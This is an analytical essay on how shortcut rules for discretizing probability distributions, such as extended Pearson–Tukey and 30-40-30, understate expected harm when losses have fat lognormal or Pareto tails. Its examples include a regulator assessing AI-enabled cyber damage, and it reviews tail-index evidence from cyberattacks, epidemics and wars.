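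The beta prime errors in the mean look tiny partly because they are measured in standard deviations. Hammond and Bickel rescaled every curve to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This was reasonable, because moving a curve along the axis changes the percentage error in its mean without changing its shape. But the standard deviation of a heavily skewed quantity can be much larger than its mean. For the regulator's lognormal damage, with a σ of 2, it is 7.3 times the mean, so an error of 1% of a standard deviation is an error of 7.3% in the expected damage.

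Hammond and Bickel (2012), in *Online Supplement for Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, tested a cruder rule by Zaino and D'Errico, which gives a third each to P11, P50 and P89. On beta primes, its error in the mean was 0.2% of a standard deviation, smaller than that of 30-40-30, although its outer points are slightly nearer the median. The heavier weights on those points make up for some of the missing tail, but they also make the rule's average error in the mean twice that of 30-40-30 on bell-shaped betas.

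All the shortcuts fail on U-shaped betas, where the likeliest values lie at both ends. Pearson–Tukey's worst error in the mean there was 41% of a standard deviation, and 30-40-30's was 45%. Damage from an attack that either dies out early or spreads through nearly the whole network would have this shape. Hammond and Bickel advise against using any of the shortcuts on such distributions and prefer a method that starts from the actual curve, such as the bracket mean.

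They generally advise analysts who have only percentiles to use extended Pearson–Tukey and refine the most important quantities later. They say the bracket median "performs quite poorly and should be avoided" by anyone who wants to preserve the mean or the variance. Using five brackets instead of three improves it, but not enough to match the better three-point rules.

### Why bracket means understate the variance

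The bracket mean method matched the mean exactly for every distribution tested, but with three brackets it underestimated the variance by more than the 30-40-30 rule did. Miller and Rice (1983) had already proved in *Discrete Approximations of Probability Distributions* that the bracket mean method always underestimates the variance.

The proof depends on the fact that the average of the outcomes' squares is larger than the square of their average, unless all the outcomes are the same. For example, if the outcomes 2 and 10 are equally likely, the square of their average is 6², or 36, while the average of their squares is (4 + 100)/2, or 52.

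The bracket-mean method keeps the mean exactly but understates the variance. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean, and within each bracket the method replaces the average of the squares with the square of the average, which is smaller. For the same reason, it understates the average of the fourth power and of every other even power. For a quantity that can't be negative, such as damage, the argument also covers odd powers, so the method understates every raw moment above the mean.

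Bracketing misses the most variance where the outcomes inside a bracket differ most. For a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1, the top quarter accounts for 97% of the variance that the three-bracket version misses, so splitting that quarter helps more than splitting any other part. In the oil example, Bickel and colleagues used four brackets with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, which separates the worst tenth from the rest. The error in the variance fell from 54% to 37%.

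### When the percentiles are wrong too

Practitioners often dismiss these comparisons, arguing that experts' percentiles are too rough for the choice of rule to matter. Hammond and Bickel (2017) tested this belief in *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error*.

They treated each of a set of beta distributions as the curve an expert had described. They then put an error range around its P10, P50 and P90 and found the other beta distributions whose percentiles fell within those ranges, any of which could be the true one. This let them compare how far the true mean might be from the mean of the expert's curve with how far apart two rules' estimates were when both were applied to that curve.

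According to UT Austin, where Bickel works, the rules' estimates of the mean usually differ by less than the expert's error, so the choice of rule has little effect. For the variance and higher moments, the choice matters even when the expert's error is large.

Cost-benefit analysis depends mainly on means, so this finding supports the practitioners, as long as the quantity has a bell shape and a maximum. An analyst with such a quantity would do better to spend the time questioning the expert. The finding is much weaker support for quantities like cyber damage, because the study used only beta distributions, and the university lists lognormals as future work. On the lognormal with a σ of 1, 25-50-25 and extended Pearson–Tukey differ by 9% of the true mean. One expert may guess too high and another too low, so asking several can reduce the error, but on a curve with a long right tail a shortcut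 gives a low answer every time.

Woodruff's doctoral thesis, *Discretization in decision analysis* (2020), supervised by Bickel, also studies inaccurate percentiles and develops a way to build a discretization for one particular decision problem. Woodruff judges the rules by the distance between cumulative curves, using a measure borrowed from stochastic optimisation, the mathematics of choices under uncertainty. Discretizations that match the cumulative curve more closely give better estimates of the chance of staying below a given value. This measure is the right test for a regulator with a legal threshold, such as a billion dollars of damage. It is less useful for expected harm, because a rule that fits the curve closely can still get the mean wrong, as the five-bracket median does.

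### The curves that the map leaves out

Hammond and Bickel's map, the widest of these tests, extends to a squared skewness of 4 and a kurtosis of 10, so the evidence goes no further.

The lognormal is not part of Pearson's system. Hammond and Bickel argue that their beta prime region contains curves of similar shape, and they cite Pearson and Tukey's finding that distributions with the same skewness and kurtosis are often very close to each other. If that is right, a lognormal counts as tested when its skewness and kurtosis fall on the map. Both depend only on σ. With w standing for e raised to the power σ²:

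- squared skewness = (w + 2)²(w − 1)
- kurtosis = w⁴ + 2w³ + 3w² − 3

A lognormal falls on the map only if its P90 is less than about twice its median. Kurtosis sets this limit because it reaches 10 at a σ of 0.53 (w = 1.325), while squared skewness doesn't reach 4 until σ is 0.55. The logarithm's P90 is 1.28 standard deviations above its median, so at a σ of 0.53 the lognormal's P90 is e^(1.28 × 0.53) = 1.97 times its median.

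This is a narrow range for harm. A lognormal with a σ of 1 has a P90 of 3.6 times its median, a squared skewness of 38 and a kurtosis of 114. The regulator's experts put P90 at 13 times the median, which for a lognormal implies a σ of about 2 and a kurtosis of about 9.2 million. Actual losses from cyberattacks appear at least as heavy-tailed. In the UK survey of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the P95 cost was 20 times the P75 cost, compared with 1.7 times for a lognormal at the edge of the map.

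All-or-nothing hazards are also missing. A hazard with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year, and otherwise none, has a squared skewness of 7.1. An all-or-nothing hazard falls within the map only if its yearly probability is above about 15%.

Pareto distributions are further away still. A Pareto distribution with a tail index α of 4 or less has no finite kurtosis, so it cannot be placed on any map of this kind, however large. Kurtosis depends on the average fourth power, and each tenfold increase in size multiplies the fourth power by 10,000 and divides the probability by 10 to the power α. When α is 4 or less, each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds at least as much to the average as the one before, and the total is infinite. With an index above 4 the kurtosis is finite, but the squared skewness is always more than 4, so these distributions also lie outside the map's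 edge.

The map includes some tails that fall as a power of size, because beta prime distributions have them, but these tails are steep. The kurtosis limit implies that the fattest tail among the tested curves with a minimum and no maximum has an index of about 9. With that index, the chance of exceeding a size falls a billionfold each time the size grows tenfold, far too fast for rare disasters to contribute much of the mean.

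Hammond and Bickel acknowledge that the limits of their range are arbitrary, but report that their conclusions did not change when they tried a range 50% larger in each direction. The larger range ends at a squared skewness of 6 and a kurtosis of 15. It includes lognormals only up to a σ of 0.63, at which the P90 is 2.2 times the median. Its heaviest beta prime tail has an index of about 7, and it includes Pareto distributions only if their index is at least about 16. Nearly all plausible distributions of catastrophic harm lie well outside this larger range.

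Other studies tested a slightly wider range of distributions. Pearson and Tukey's original 96 curves included 11 that fall outside the 2013 map, with kurtosis between 10 and 20, which corresponds to lognormals with a σ of up to 0.69. Johnson (1998), in *The robustness of mean and variance approximations in risk analysis*, added gamma, lognormal and F distributions to the usual betas. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Approximating Continuous Probability Distributions Using the 10th, 50th, and 90th Percentiles*, tested P10-P50-P90 rules on a different system of curves, which the statistician N. L. Johnson published in 1949. That system includes the lognormal, but all its curves have finite moments of every order, so none has a power-law tail.

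The reply about the larger range also concerns the conclusions, which are mostly about which rule is best, and a ranking can stay the same while every rule in it becomes less accurate. Keefer and Bodily's 1983 paper has an example in a small table of lognormals with σ from 0.1 to 1.5. Extended Pearson–Tukey was more accurate than 30-40-30 on every curve skewed enough for the errors to be visible. At σ = 0.5, just inside the edge of the later map, it understated the mean by 0.07% and the variance by 6%. At σ = 1.5 it was still the better rule, but it understated the mean by 8% and the variance by 77%.

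## Measuring what is lost when the tail is fat

Keefer and Bodily tested lognormals only up to a σ of 1.5, but the regulator's damage estimate has a σ of 2. For lognormal and Pareto distributions, short formulas give the true mean and every percentile, so we can calculate how much of the mean each rule loses as the tail gets fatter.

### Errors on lognormal and Pareto distributions

For a lognormal with a median of 1, each percentile is e to the power zσ, where z is how many standard deviations the percentile lies above the median of a normal curve. The value of z is −1.645 for P5 and 1.645 for P95. At a σ of 2, P5 is 0.037 and P95 is 26.84, so the extended Pearson–Tukey estimate of the mean is 0.185 × 0.037 + 0.630 × 1 + 0.185 × 26.84 = 5.60. The true mean is e², or 7.39, so the estimate is 24% too low.

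For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the value that outcomes exceed with probability p is p^(−1/α), and the mean is α/(α − 1). With an α of 1.1, P5 is 1.048, P50 is 1.878 and P95 is 15.23. The Pearson–Tukey rule estimates the mean as 4.19 from these values, but the true mean is 11, so the rule misses 62% of it.

The same steps give the errors of the other rules:

| Rule | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Lognormal, σ = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
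|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4, P50, P96 (0.164, 0.672, 0.164) | −17% | −64% | −12% | −59% |
| Extended Pearson–Tukey | −24% | −71% | −15% | −62% |
| 30-40-30 | −42% | −84% | −22% | −68% |
| 25-50-25 | −49% | −86% | −26% | −71% |
| Bracket median, five brackets | −53% | −88% | −28% | −72% |
| True mean | 7.39 | 90.0 | 3 | 11 |

The first row is Hammond and Bickel's rule for quantities with a minimum but no maximum, which was almost exact at a σ of 1. It is still the best in every column because its high value is furthest into the tail, but at a σ of 3 it loses almost two thirds of the mean.

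In the regulator's case the true mean is about $740 million, but Pearson–Tukey, the most respected shortcut, estimates $560 million. Half of that is $280 million, less than the $300 million cost, so the regulator would reject the rule, as it would with 30-40-30. The P4-P50-P96 estimate is $612 million. Half of that is $306 million, so the rule passes by $6 million.

Megill found that 30-40-30 loses 45% of the mean on regional field sizes, and Bickel and colleagues confirmed this. The loss occurs at a σ of about 2.07, where P90 is 14 times the median. The regulator's P90 is 13 times the median, so the damage estimate is almost as skewed.

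The errors are larger for the lognormal with a σ of 2 than for the Pareto with an α of 1.5, because more of the lognormal's mean comes from outcomes beyond each rule's highest value. The error can therefore be large even when the distribution is not a power law.

A distribution with moderate percentiles can also produce a large error. In a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, P95 is 8.1 times the median. A lognormal with a σ of 1.27 has the same ratio, but Pearson–Tukey loses only 4% of the lognormal's mean, compared with 62% of the Pareto's.

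### How much of the mean lies in the tail

A weighted average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so no weighting of P10, P50 and P90 can give the right mean when the mean is above P90. This happens in both the lognormal with a σ of 3, where the mean is 90 and P90 is 47, and the Pareto with an α of 1.1, where the mean is 11 and P90 is 8.1. A lognormal's mean is above P90 if σ is more than 2.56, and above P95 if σ is more than 3.29. A Pareto's mean is above P90 if α is less than about 1.16, and above P95 if α is less than about 1.06.

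The tail share shows how much a rule has to account for with its highest branch. Statisticians also call it the quantile contribution, the term in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025). Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive a simple formula for the Pareto distribution. For a minimum of 1, the derivation goes like this:

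1. Choose a probability p, such as 0.01 for the worst 1% of outcomes. These outcomes start at p to the power −1/α.
2. In a Pareto distribution, the average of all outcomes above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Multiply this average by p to get the amount that the worst outcomes add to the mean.
3. Divide by the whole mean, α/(α − 1). This factor cancels, leaving p times p to the power −1/α.

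The worst fraction p of outcomes therefore contributes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. When α is 1.1, the exponent is 1/11, so the worst 1% of outcomes contribute 0.01^(1/11), or 66%, of the mean.

For a lognormal, the share of the expected value above a percentile is the probability that a standard normal variable is below σ − z, where z is the percentile's standard normal score. At a σ of 2, the share above P90 is the probability of being below 2 − 1.28 = 0.72, which is 76%.

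| Distribution | Above P90 | Above P95 | Above P99 | Above P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 96% | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 81% | 76% | 66% | 53% |

In the last row, outcomes above P95 account for 8.4 of the mean of 11. Pearson–Tukey's high branch contributes 0.185 × 15.23, or 2.8, and that branch also represents some outcomes below P95. Its weight is almost four times the 5% probability of exceeding P95, but that is far too little when the average outcome above P95 is 11 times P95.

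The formula uses the tail index as α, but some writers define the exponent differently. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the density curve, which is the tail index plus 1. Its example is a wealth distribution with an exponent of 2.1, and so a tail index of 1.1, in which the richer half of the population holds about 94% of the wealth. An analyst who took 2.1 for the tail index would calculate that the richest 1% hold 9% of the wealth instead of the correct 66%.

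### Why extra brackets recover so little

The five-bracket median has the largest error in every column because the median of its top bracket is far below the mean. A Pareto tail that starts at h has a median of h · 2^(1/α) and a mean of h · α/(α − 1). When α is 1.1, the median is 1.9h and the mean is 11h, so using the median omits 83% of the top bracket's contribution to the overall mean.

This ratio is the same wherever the bracket starts. Using more brackets moves h further out, but the median of the new top bracket is still only about a sixth of its mean. For an α of 1.1, the method still loses 55% of the mean with 100 brackets and 44% with 1,000. For the lognormal with a σ of 2, going from five brackets to 100 reduces the loss from 53% to 14%, because a lognormal's tail becomes steeper further out.

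The bracket-mean method has no such error if the analyst knows the top bracket's mean, but it may not be possible to estimate that mean accurately from data. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1 and measured the share held by the top 1% of each sample. The true share is 66%, but the average measured share was 41% with 1,000 observations and 61% with 100 million. Most samples contain too few of the largest outcomes, so an analyst who takes bracket means from a sample will usually underestimate the top bracket's mean.

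### When the mean is infinite

At an α of 1 the Pareto has an infinite mean, but all its percentiles are finite. P50 is 2, P90 is 10 and P95 is 20 times the minimum. Any rule made of percentiles therefore gives a finite estimate:

- Extended Pearson–Tukey: 5.2
- 30-40-30: 4.1
- 25-50-25: 3.8
- Five-bracket median: 3.6

At an α of 0.8, with an even fatter tail, Pearson–Tukey gives 9.5. These results look ordinary, and nothing warns the analyst that the quantity has no finite mean.

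No real harm is infinite, so one might object that the infinite mean has no practical relevance. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) describes two ways of adding an upper limit to a Pareto distribution. An analyst can remove all outcomes above the limit and rescale the probabilities of the rest, or keep those outcomes and count each as equal to the limit. Both give a finite mean.

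But the size of the error then depends largely on the limit placed on losses. Suppose incidents cost at least $1 million, α is 1, and the analyst counts larger losses as equal to the limit. The mean is $7.9 million with a limit of $1 billion and $14.8 million with a limit of $1 trillion. Pearson–Tukey estimates $5.2 million in both cases, which is 35% too low with the first limit and 65% too low with the second.

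### Four distributions with the same percentiles

Suppose a second panel of experts gives the regulator a P5 of $10 million, a median of $100 million and a P95 of $1 billion, or 0.1, 1 and 10 in units of $100 million. A lognormal with a σ of 1.4 fits these values exactly. So do three other distributions that match this lognormal up to P95 and then have Pareto tails with an α of 1.5, 1.1 or 1.05.

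All four have the same outcomes in 95 years out of 100, and these add 1.59 to the mean. A Pareto tail that starts at 10 has an average of 10 × α/(α − 1), and the analyst multiplies this by its probability of 0.05. With an α of 1.1 the average is 110, which adds 5.5 and gives a total of 7.09. The other tails work in the same way:

| Tail above P95 | P99 | P99.9 | Mean | Share of the mean above P95 | Pearson–Tukey error |
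|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 26 | 76 | 2.66 | 40% | −6% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 29 | 136 | 3.09 | 49% | −19% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 43 | 350 | 7.09 | 78% | −65% |
| Pareto, α = 1.05 | 46 | 415 | 12.09 | 87% | −79% |

Pearson–Tukey gives 0.185 × 0.1 + 0.630 × 1 + 0.185 × 10 = 2.50 for all four distributions. Their P10, P30, P70 and P90 are also identical, so the 30-40-30 rule gives 2.25 for all four and the five-bracket median gives 1.95.

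Asking the experts for P99 as well might not separate the distributions, even though their means differ by a factor of 4.5. P99 ranges only from 26 to 46, a factor of less than two, and experts could easily be wrong by that much about a once-a-century event. The Pareto with an α of 1.5 is especially hard to tell from the lognormal, because at P95 the lognormal's tail probability falls about as fast as that of a Pareto with an α of 1.47, and it falls faster only further out.

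The regulator's rule is worth its cost if mean damage is more than $600 million. Going by the means in the table, it is not worth its cost for the lognormal ($266 million) or for an α of 1.5 ($309 million), but it is for the two fatter tails ($709 million and $1.21 billion). The Pearson–Tukey estimate is $250 million in all four cases, so with that estimate the rule never appears worth its cost.

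If the regulator considers the four tails equally likely, the mean is the average of the four means, $623 million, and the rule passes. The fattest tail supplies almost half of that figure. Taleb and Douady prove that the tail's share of the mean rises more when α falls than it drops when α rises by the same amount. When α is 1.5, the top 1% of outcomes supply 22% of a Pareto distribution's mean. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average of the two shares is 30%. An analyst who is unsure of α and uses a middle value therefore understates both the mean and the tail's share of it.

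### What an upper limit changes

A fair objection to the last two rows is that a Pareto tail without a limit includes impossible losses. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) warns that a strict Pareto gives some probability to unreasonably large or impossible claims, and adapts the method for data with a maximum possible loss, such as a policy limit or the value of the insured buildings.

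The objection could change the regulator's decision. If the analyst caps each year's damage at $1 trillion, counting anything larger as $1 trillion, the mean falls from $709 million to $458 million for an α of 1.1 and from $1.21 billion to $501 million for an α of 1.05. The rule then fails for all four tails. It passes with an α of 1.05 only if a year's damage can reach about $20 trillion, and with an α of 1.1 only if it can reach about $4 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

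That is a good reason to doubt the unlimited means for damage to computers and businesses, but a weaker one if the analyst also counts deaths. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would cost $35 quadrillion. The limit depends on which harms the model includes, and the analyst should choose it explicitly.

Even with a limit of $1 trillion, the Pearson–Tukey shortcut misses 45% of the mean when α is 1.1 and 50% when α is 1.05. If the rule cost $200 million, it would pass for both tails based on the full mean, but the shortcut would still reject it.

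### Multiplying uncertain factors

When a model multiplies independent factors, the mean of the product is the product of the means. The same is true in a decision tree with a branch for each value of each factor, so errors in the means compound. If a discretization gives 90% of the true mean of each factor, the tree gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the true mean of the product of two factors.

The product of four independent lognormal factors, each with a median of 1 and a σ of 1, is also lognormal. The variances of the logarithms add, so the product has a σ of 2 and a mean of 7.39.

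| Rule | Error on one factor | Error on the product after discretizing each factor | Error after discretizing the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson–Tukey | −1.5% | −6% | −24% |
| 30-40-30 | −5% | −19% | −42% |
| 25-50-25 | −11% | −37% | −49% |
| Bracket median, five brackets | −13% | −43% | −53% |

The five-bracket median has an error of 13% on one factor, which an analyst might accept, but it loses 43% of the product. With eight such factors, it would lose 68%, while Pearson–Tukey would lose 11%.

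Every rule does better when applied to the separate factors than to the finished product, because the tree then contains paths on which several factors are high at once. With Pearson–Tukey, the path with all four factors at P95 has a value of 720 and a probability of about 1 in 850, whereas discretizing the product gives no value above 26.8. A model that reduces an intermediate result to three values before the next step therefore loses much of the tail that the separate branches had kept.

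A single fat-tailed factor can make discretization lose most of a product's mean. If three factors are lognormal with σ = 1 and the fourth is Pareto with α = 1.1, the Pearson–Tukey method loses 64% of the mean. Nearly all of this loss comes from the Pareto factor, so better rules for the other three would barely change it.

### When the factors rise together

Independence is a strong assumption for AI misuse. A new model that makes attacks easier could increase the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm at the same time. High values of these factors would then occur together more often than independence implies.

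In the example with four lognormal factors, the mean depends heavily on the correlation between their logarithms. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the product's logarithm is 4 + 12ρ and the mean is e to the power 2 + 6ρ:

| Correlation ρ | True mean | Pearson–Tukey applied to the product | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 | −24% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 15 | −55% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 34 | −77% |
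| 1 | 2,981 | 134 | −95.5% |

At a correlation of 1, the product is a single factor raised to the fourth power. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 4, although the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 1. The worst 0.1% of outcomes account for 82% of the mean.

Discretizing the factors and ignoring the correlation between them are separate errors. A tree that treats the factors as independent gives 7.0 whatever their true correlation. At a correlation of 0.25, it loses 79% of the mean, more than Pearson–Tukey loses on the correctly correlated product. A Monte Carlo simulation with independent factors would give a mean of 7.4, which is almost as far off. Replacing the tree with a simulation therefore corrects the discretization but not the missing correlation.

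Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and real factors have less room to rise, since a success probability can't exceed 1 and the number of attackers is limited. But the mean is more than four times as large at a correlation of 0.25 as at zero, so a model can still be badly wrong when the link between its factors is much weaker.

### Adding up many incidents

Relative errors in the mean compound when a model multiplies quantities, but not when it adds them. If each incident's expected cost is 15% too low, the expected cost of 100 incidents is also 15% too low. However, the modeled probability of a very large total can still fall to zero.

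Suppose 100 independent incidents happen in a year, each with a Pareto cost that starts at $1 million and has an α of 1.5. Pearson–Tukey gives each incident a highest value of $7.4 million, so the total in the model can never exceed $737 million. Under the true distribution, the chance that at least one of the 100 incidents costs more than $1 billion is about 1 in 300. A regulator with a billion-dollar threshold who relied on the model would conclude that costs could not cross it.

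*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) proves that, for sums of independent quantities with power-law tails and an α above 2, cutting off each quantity's tail can make the estimated chance of an extreme total negligible compared with the true one. This happens because a very large total usually comes from one enormous value, and the cut removes such values. To keep the estimate reliable, the cut-off point has to rise faster than the number of quantities in the sum.

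### When discretizing overstates the mean

Fixed rules can also overestimate the mean, mostly for quantities with a firm upper limit, because the high branch then gives extra weight to outcomes that cannot happen.

In the second panel's estimate, if a cap on the regulator's liability meant that the worst 5% of years all cost exactly $1 billion, the mean would be $209 million, and Pearson–Tukey's $250 million would be 20% too high. With a Pareto tail of α = 1.1, the rule overstates the mean as long as the cap is below about 2.3 times P95. The rule could easily overstate the mean loss of an insurer whose policies limit each claim, even though the underlying losses have a fat tail.

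Hammond and Bickel found the same direction of error on some beta distributions. The 30-40-30 rule overstated the mean by an average of 15% of a standard deviation on U-shaped distributions and 3% on J-shaped ones. Pearson–Tukey slightly understated the mean on both, so the direction of the error also depends on the rule.

Pearson–Tukey can overestimate or underestimate the expected damage from all-or-nothing hazards. Suppose a hazard causes either $1 billion of damage in a year or none. If the probability of damage is 6%, P95 is $1 billion and the median is zero, so the rule gives an expected damage of $185 million. The true figure is $60 million. If the probability is 4%, all three percentiles are zero and the rule gives zero, but the true figure is $40 million. A small change in the expert's probability therefore moves the estimate from about three times the true figure to zero. The rule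 gives zero expected damage for any such hazard with an annual probability below 5%, however large the damage would be.

An overestimate can also come from the calculation that follows the discretization. In the oil example from Bickel and colleagues, the government took a larger share of large fields, so a field's value sometimes rose more slowly than its size. The three-bracket mean then overstated the average value by 2%, because replacing a range of sizes with their average ignores that large fields add less value per barrel. Damage could level off in this way if, for example, a cyberattack can do a company little more harm once all its systems are down.

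### Benefits with fat tails

The arithmetic is the same for harms and benefits, as the undervalued oil fields show. The benefits of new medicines or technologies may also come mostly from a few great successes, and a shortcut rule would lose those in the same way.

This error can change the decision when a model compares uncertain benefits with uncertain harms. Suppose an AI tool has lognormal benefits with a median of $100 million and a σ of 2, and lognormal harms with a median of $300 million and a σ of 1. The mean benefit is $739 million and the mean harm is $495 million, so the tool is worth having on average. The 30-40-30 rule estimates the mean benefit at $432 million and the mean harm at $469 million. A regulator who used these estimates would ban the tool, because the rule underestimates the benefit by 42% and the harm by only 5%.

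If the benefits and harms have the same σ, the rule cuts both by the same percentage. The larger one still appears larger, but the difference between them shrinks. A known cost, such as the $300 million for compliance, is not cut, so it can exceed the reduced difference even when the full difference would have justified paying it.

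## Finding out whether a harm has a fat tail

The four distributions that fitted the second panel's percentiles had means between $266 million and $1.21 billion. The regulator cannot choose among them from P5, P50 and P95 alone. An analyst can look for further evidence in the mechanism that causes the harm, records of similar losses, the ratio of P95 to the median, and disagreement between experts. The mechanism comes first because it is easy to check and determines which past losses count as similar.

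### Whether the harm can multiply or spread

One fall from a ladder does not cause others, so a country's yearly deaths from such falls stay close to their average. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) warn policymakers against comparing these deaths with deaths from contagious disease, because infections spread from person to person.

An outbreak's death toll can have a fat tail even if its growth rate doesn't, as Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. Suppose each outbreak starts with one case and grows exponentially for t days at its own rate, drawn from a thin-tailed exponential distribution with mean m. The final size exceeds x if the rate exceeds ln(x)/t, which has a probability of x to the power −1/(mt). The sizes therefore follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index α of 1/(mt), so the tail gets fatter the longer growth continues.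 If growth averages 5% a day, α is 2 after 10 days, 1 after 20 days and 0.67 after 30 days.

War deaths can also grow by multiplying. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) analyzes yearly battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 interstate wars between 1946 and 2008. In each additional year, a war had about a 10% chance of becoming twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Simulated wars matched the sizes in the historical record when yearly deaths changed by such factors, but not when the intensity of fighting stayed constant.

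The evidence is better for civil wars, because the civil war simulation had no fitted parameters, while the interstate version needed adjustments. Large civil wars also tended to become less intense, which limited their final size, but interstate wars showed no such tendency. The median interstate war since 1823 had 7,900 battle deaths, but the Second World War had 16.6 million.

Cyberattacks can spread from one network to the next, or hit thousands of companies at once through software they all use. But during the NotPetya attack, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers as the news spread. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a feedback that may limit the largest losses.

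For an AI-enabled harm, the analyst should ask whether one success makes the next easier, whether many victims share a weak point, and what would stop the losses from growing. Losses mostly add up when a criminal uses a cloned voice to defraud people one at a time, but they multiply when malware breaks into common software on its own.

### Records of similar losses

**Cyberattacks.** Henderson and colleagues used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. They measured each event by its number of victims because insurance payments don't capture the full economic loss. A power law fits these counts with a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds 1.8 times as much to the mean as the range below it, so the mean is finite only if event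 size has an upper limit.

This estimate has two weaknesses. First, a lognormal fitted the data slightly better than the power law, though not significantly so, and Henderson and colleagues kept the power law partly because they wanted a worst case. Second, they estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software, would happen once in 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

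The other weakness is that the index of 0.74 is for the number of victims, not for cost. Large events may cost less per victim, and if cost is proportional to the number of victims to the power 0.7, the tail index for cost is 0.74/0.7, or 1.06, and the mean cost is finite. If cost grows faster than the number of victims, its tail is fatter than the tail for victims. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two earlier studies that estimated the index for cyber losses directly and put it between 0.6 and 0.7, similar to the estimate for victims.

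**Pandemics.** Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a tail to the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 and estimated 1/α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This puts α at 0.62, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.7, which is too wide to show whether α is below 1.

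An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world population as an upper limit. They stretched the scale of deaths so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted the tail on the stretched scale, and converted the result back. The mean death toll for all epidemics rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal with a σ of 3.6 explained them equally well. Samples simulated from this lognormal looked just like the real data on the tests Cirillo and Taleb used. The estimated α also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and it passed 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce this rise, whereas α would stay roughly constant under a true power law. Corral adds that the historical list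 is incomplete, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and without ten Spanish epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people each. If the missing epidemics are mostly small, their absence makes the tail look fatter than it is.

The shortcut rules fail even if the tail is lognormal rather than a power law. On a full lognormal with a σ of 3.6, extended Pearson–Tukey misses 89% of the mean. The choice of tail also greatly affects the estimate. When COVID-19 had killed about 1 million people, Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that had reached that size. The 18 past epidemics of at least that size averaged 21 million deaths. The lognormal gave 109 million, and a power law with an α below 1 gave infinity.

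Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, instead measured epidemics by deaths per year as a share of the world population. They fitted epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and found a tail index of 0.71, which stayed about the same when they changed each figure at random by up to 50%. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had ended many of them, so their estimate describes outbreaks without modern medicine.

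**Wars.** *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates a tail index of 0.53 for the larger interstate wars since 1823. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds 0.54 to 0.64 in three databases that also include other kinds of conflict. With an index this low, the mean depends on the upper limit, for which *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) again uses the world population.

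The index also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) finds an index of about 1.5 for single events within a war, but 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. Similarly, harm per cyberattack could have a finite mean while harm per campaign has a much fatter tail.

| Harm | Source | Sample | Tail index | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
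| Victims per cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | Victims, not dollars; a lognormal also fits |
| Deaths per epidemic | Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, about 25 in the tail | 0.62 (0.4 to 1.7) | Incomplete records |
| Deaths per epidemic | Corral | The same 72 | 0.34 to above 1, rising with the threshold | A lognormal also fits |
| Yearly epidemic deaths as a share of population | Marani and colleagues | 182 epidemics with death counts | 0.71 | Stops in 1945 |
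| Battle deaths per interstate war | *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* | 51 wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 ± 0.07 | Excludes civilian deaths |

Henderson and colleagues and the interstate war study report density exponents of 1.74 and 1.53, which are 1 higher than the tail indices in the table. An analyst who mistook them for tail indices would wrongly conclude that the means are finite.

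### What carries over to harm from AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) names the lack of historical data as one reason for the uncertainty about AI risk. When the record is short, it is tempting to treat the worst event so far as the worst possible. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, a term from Taleb.

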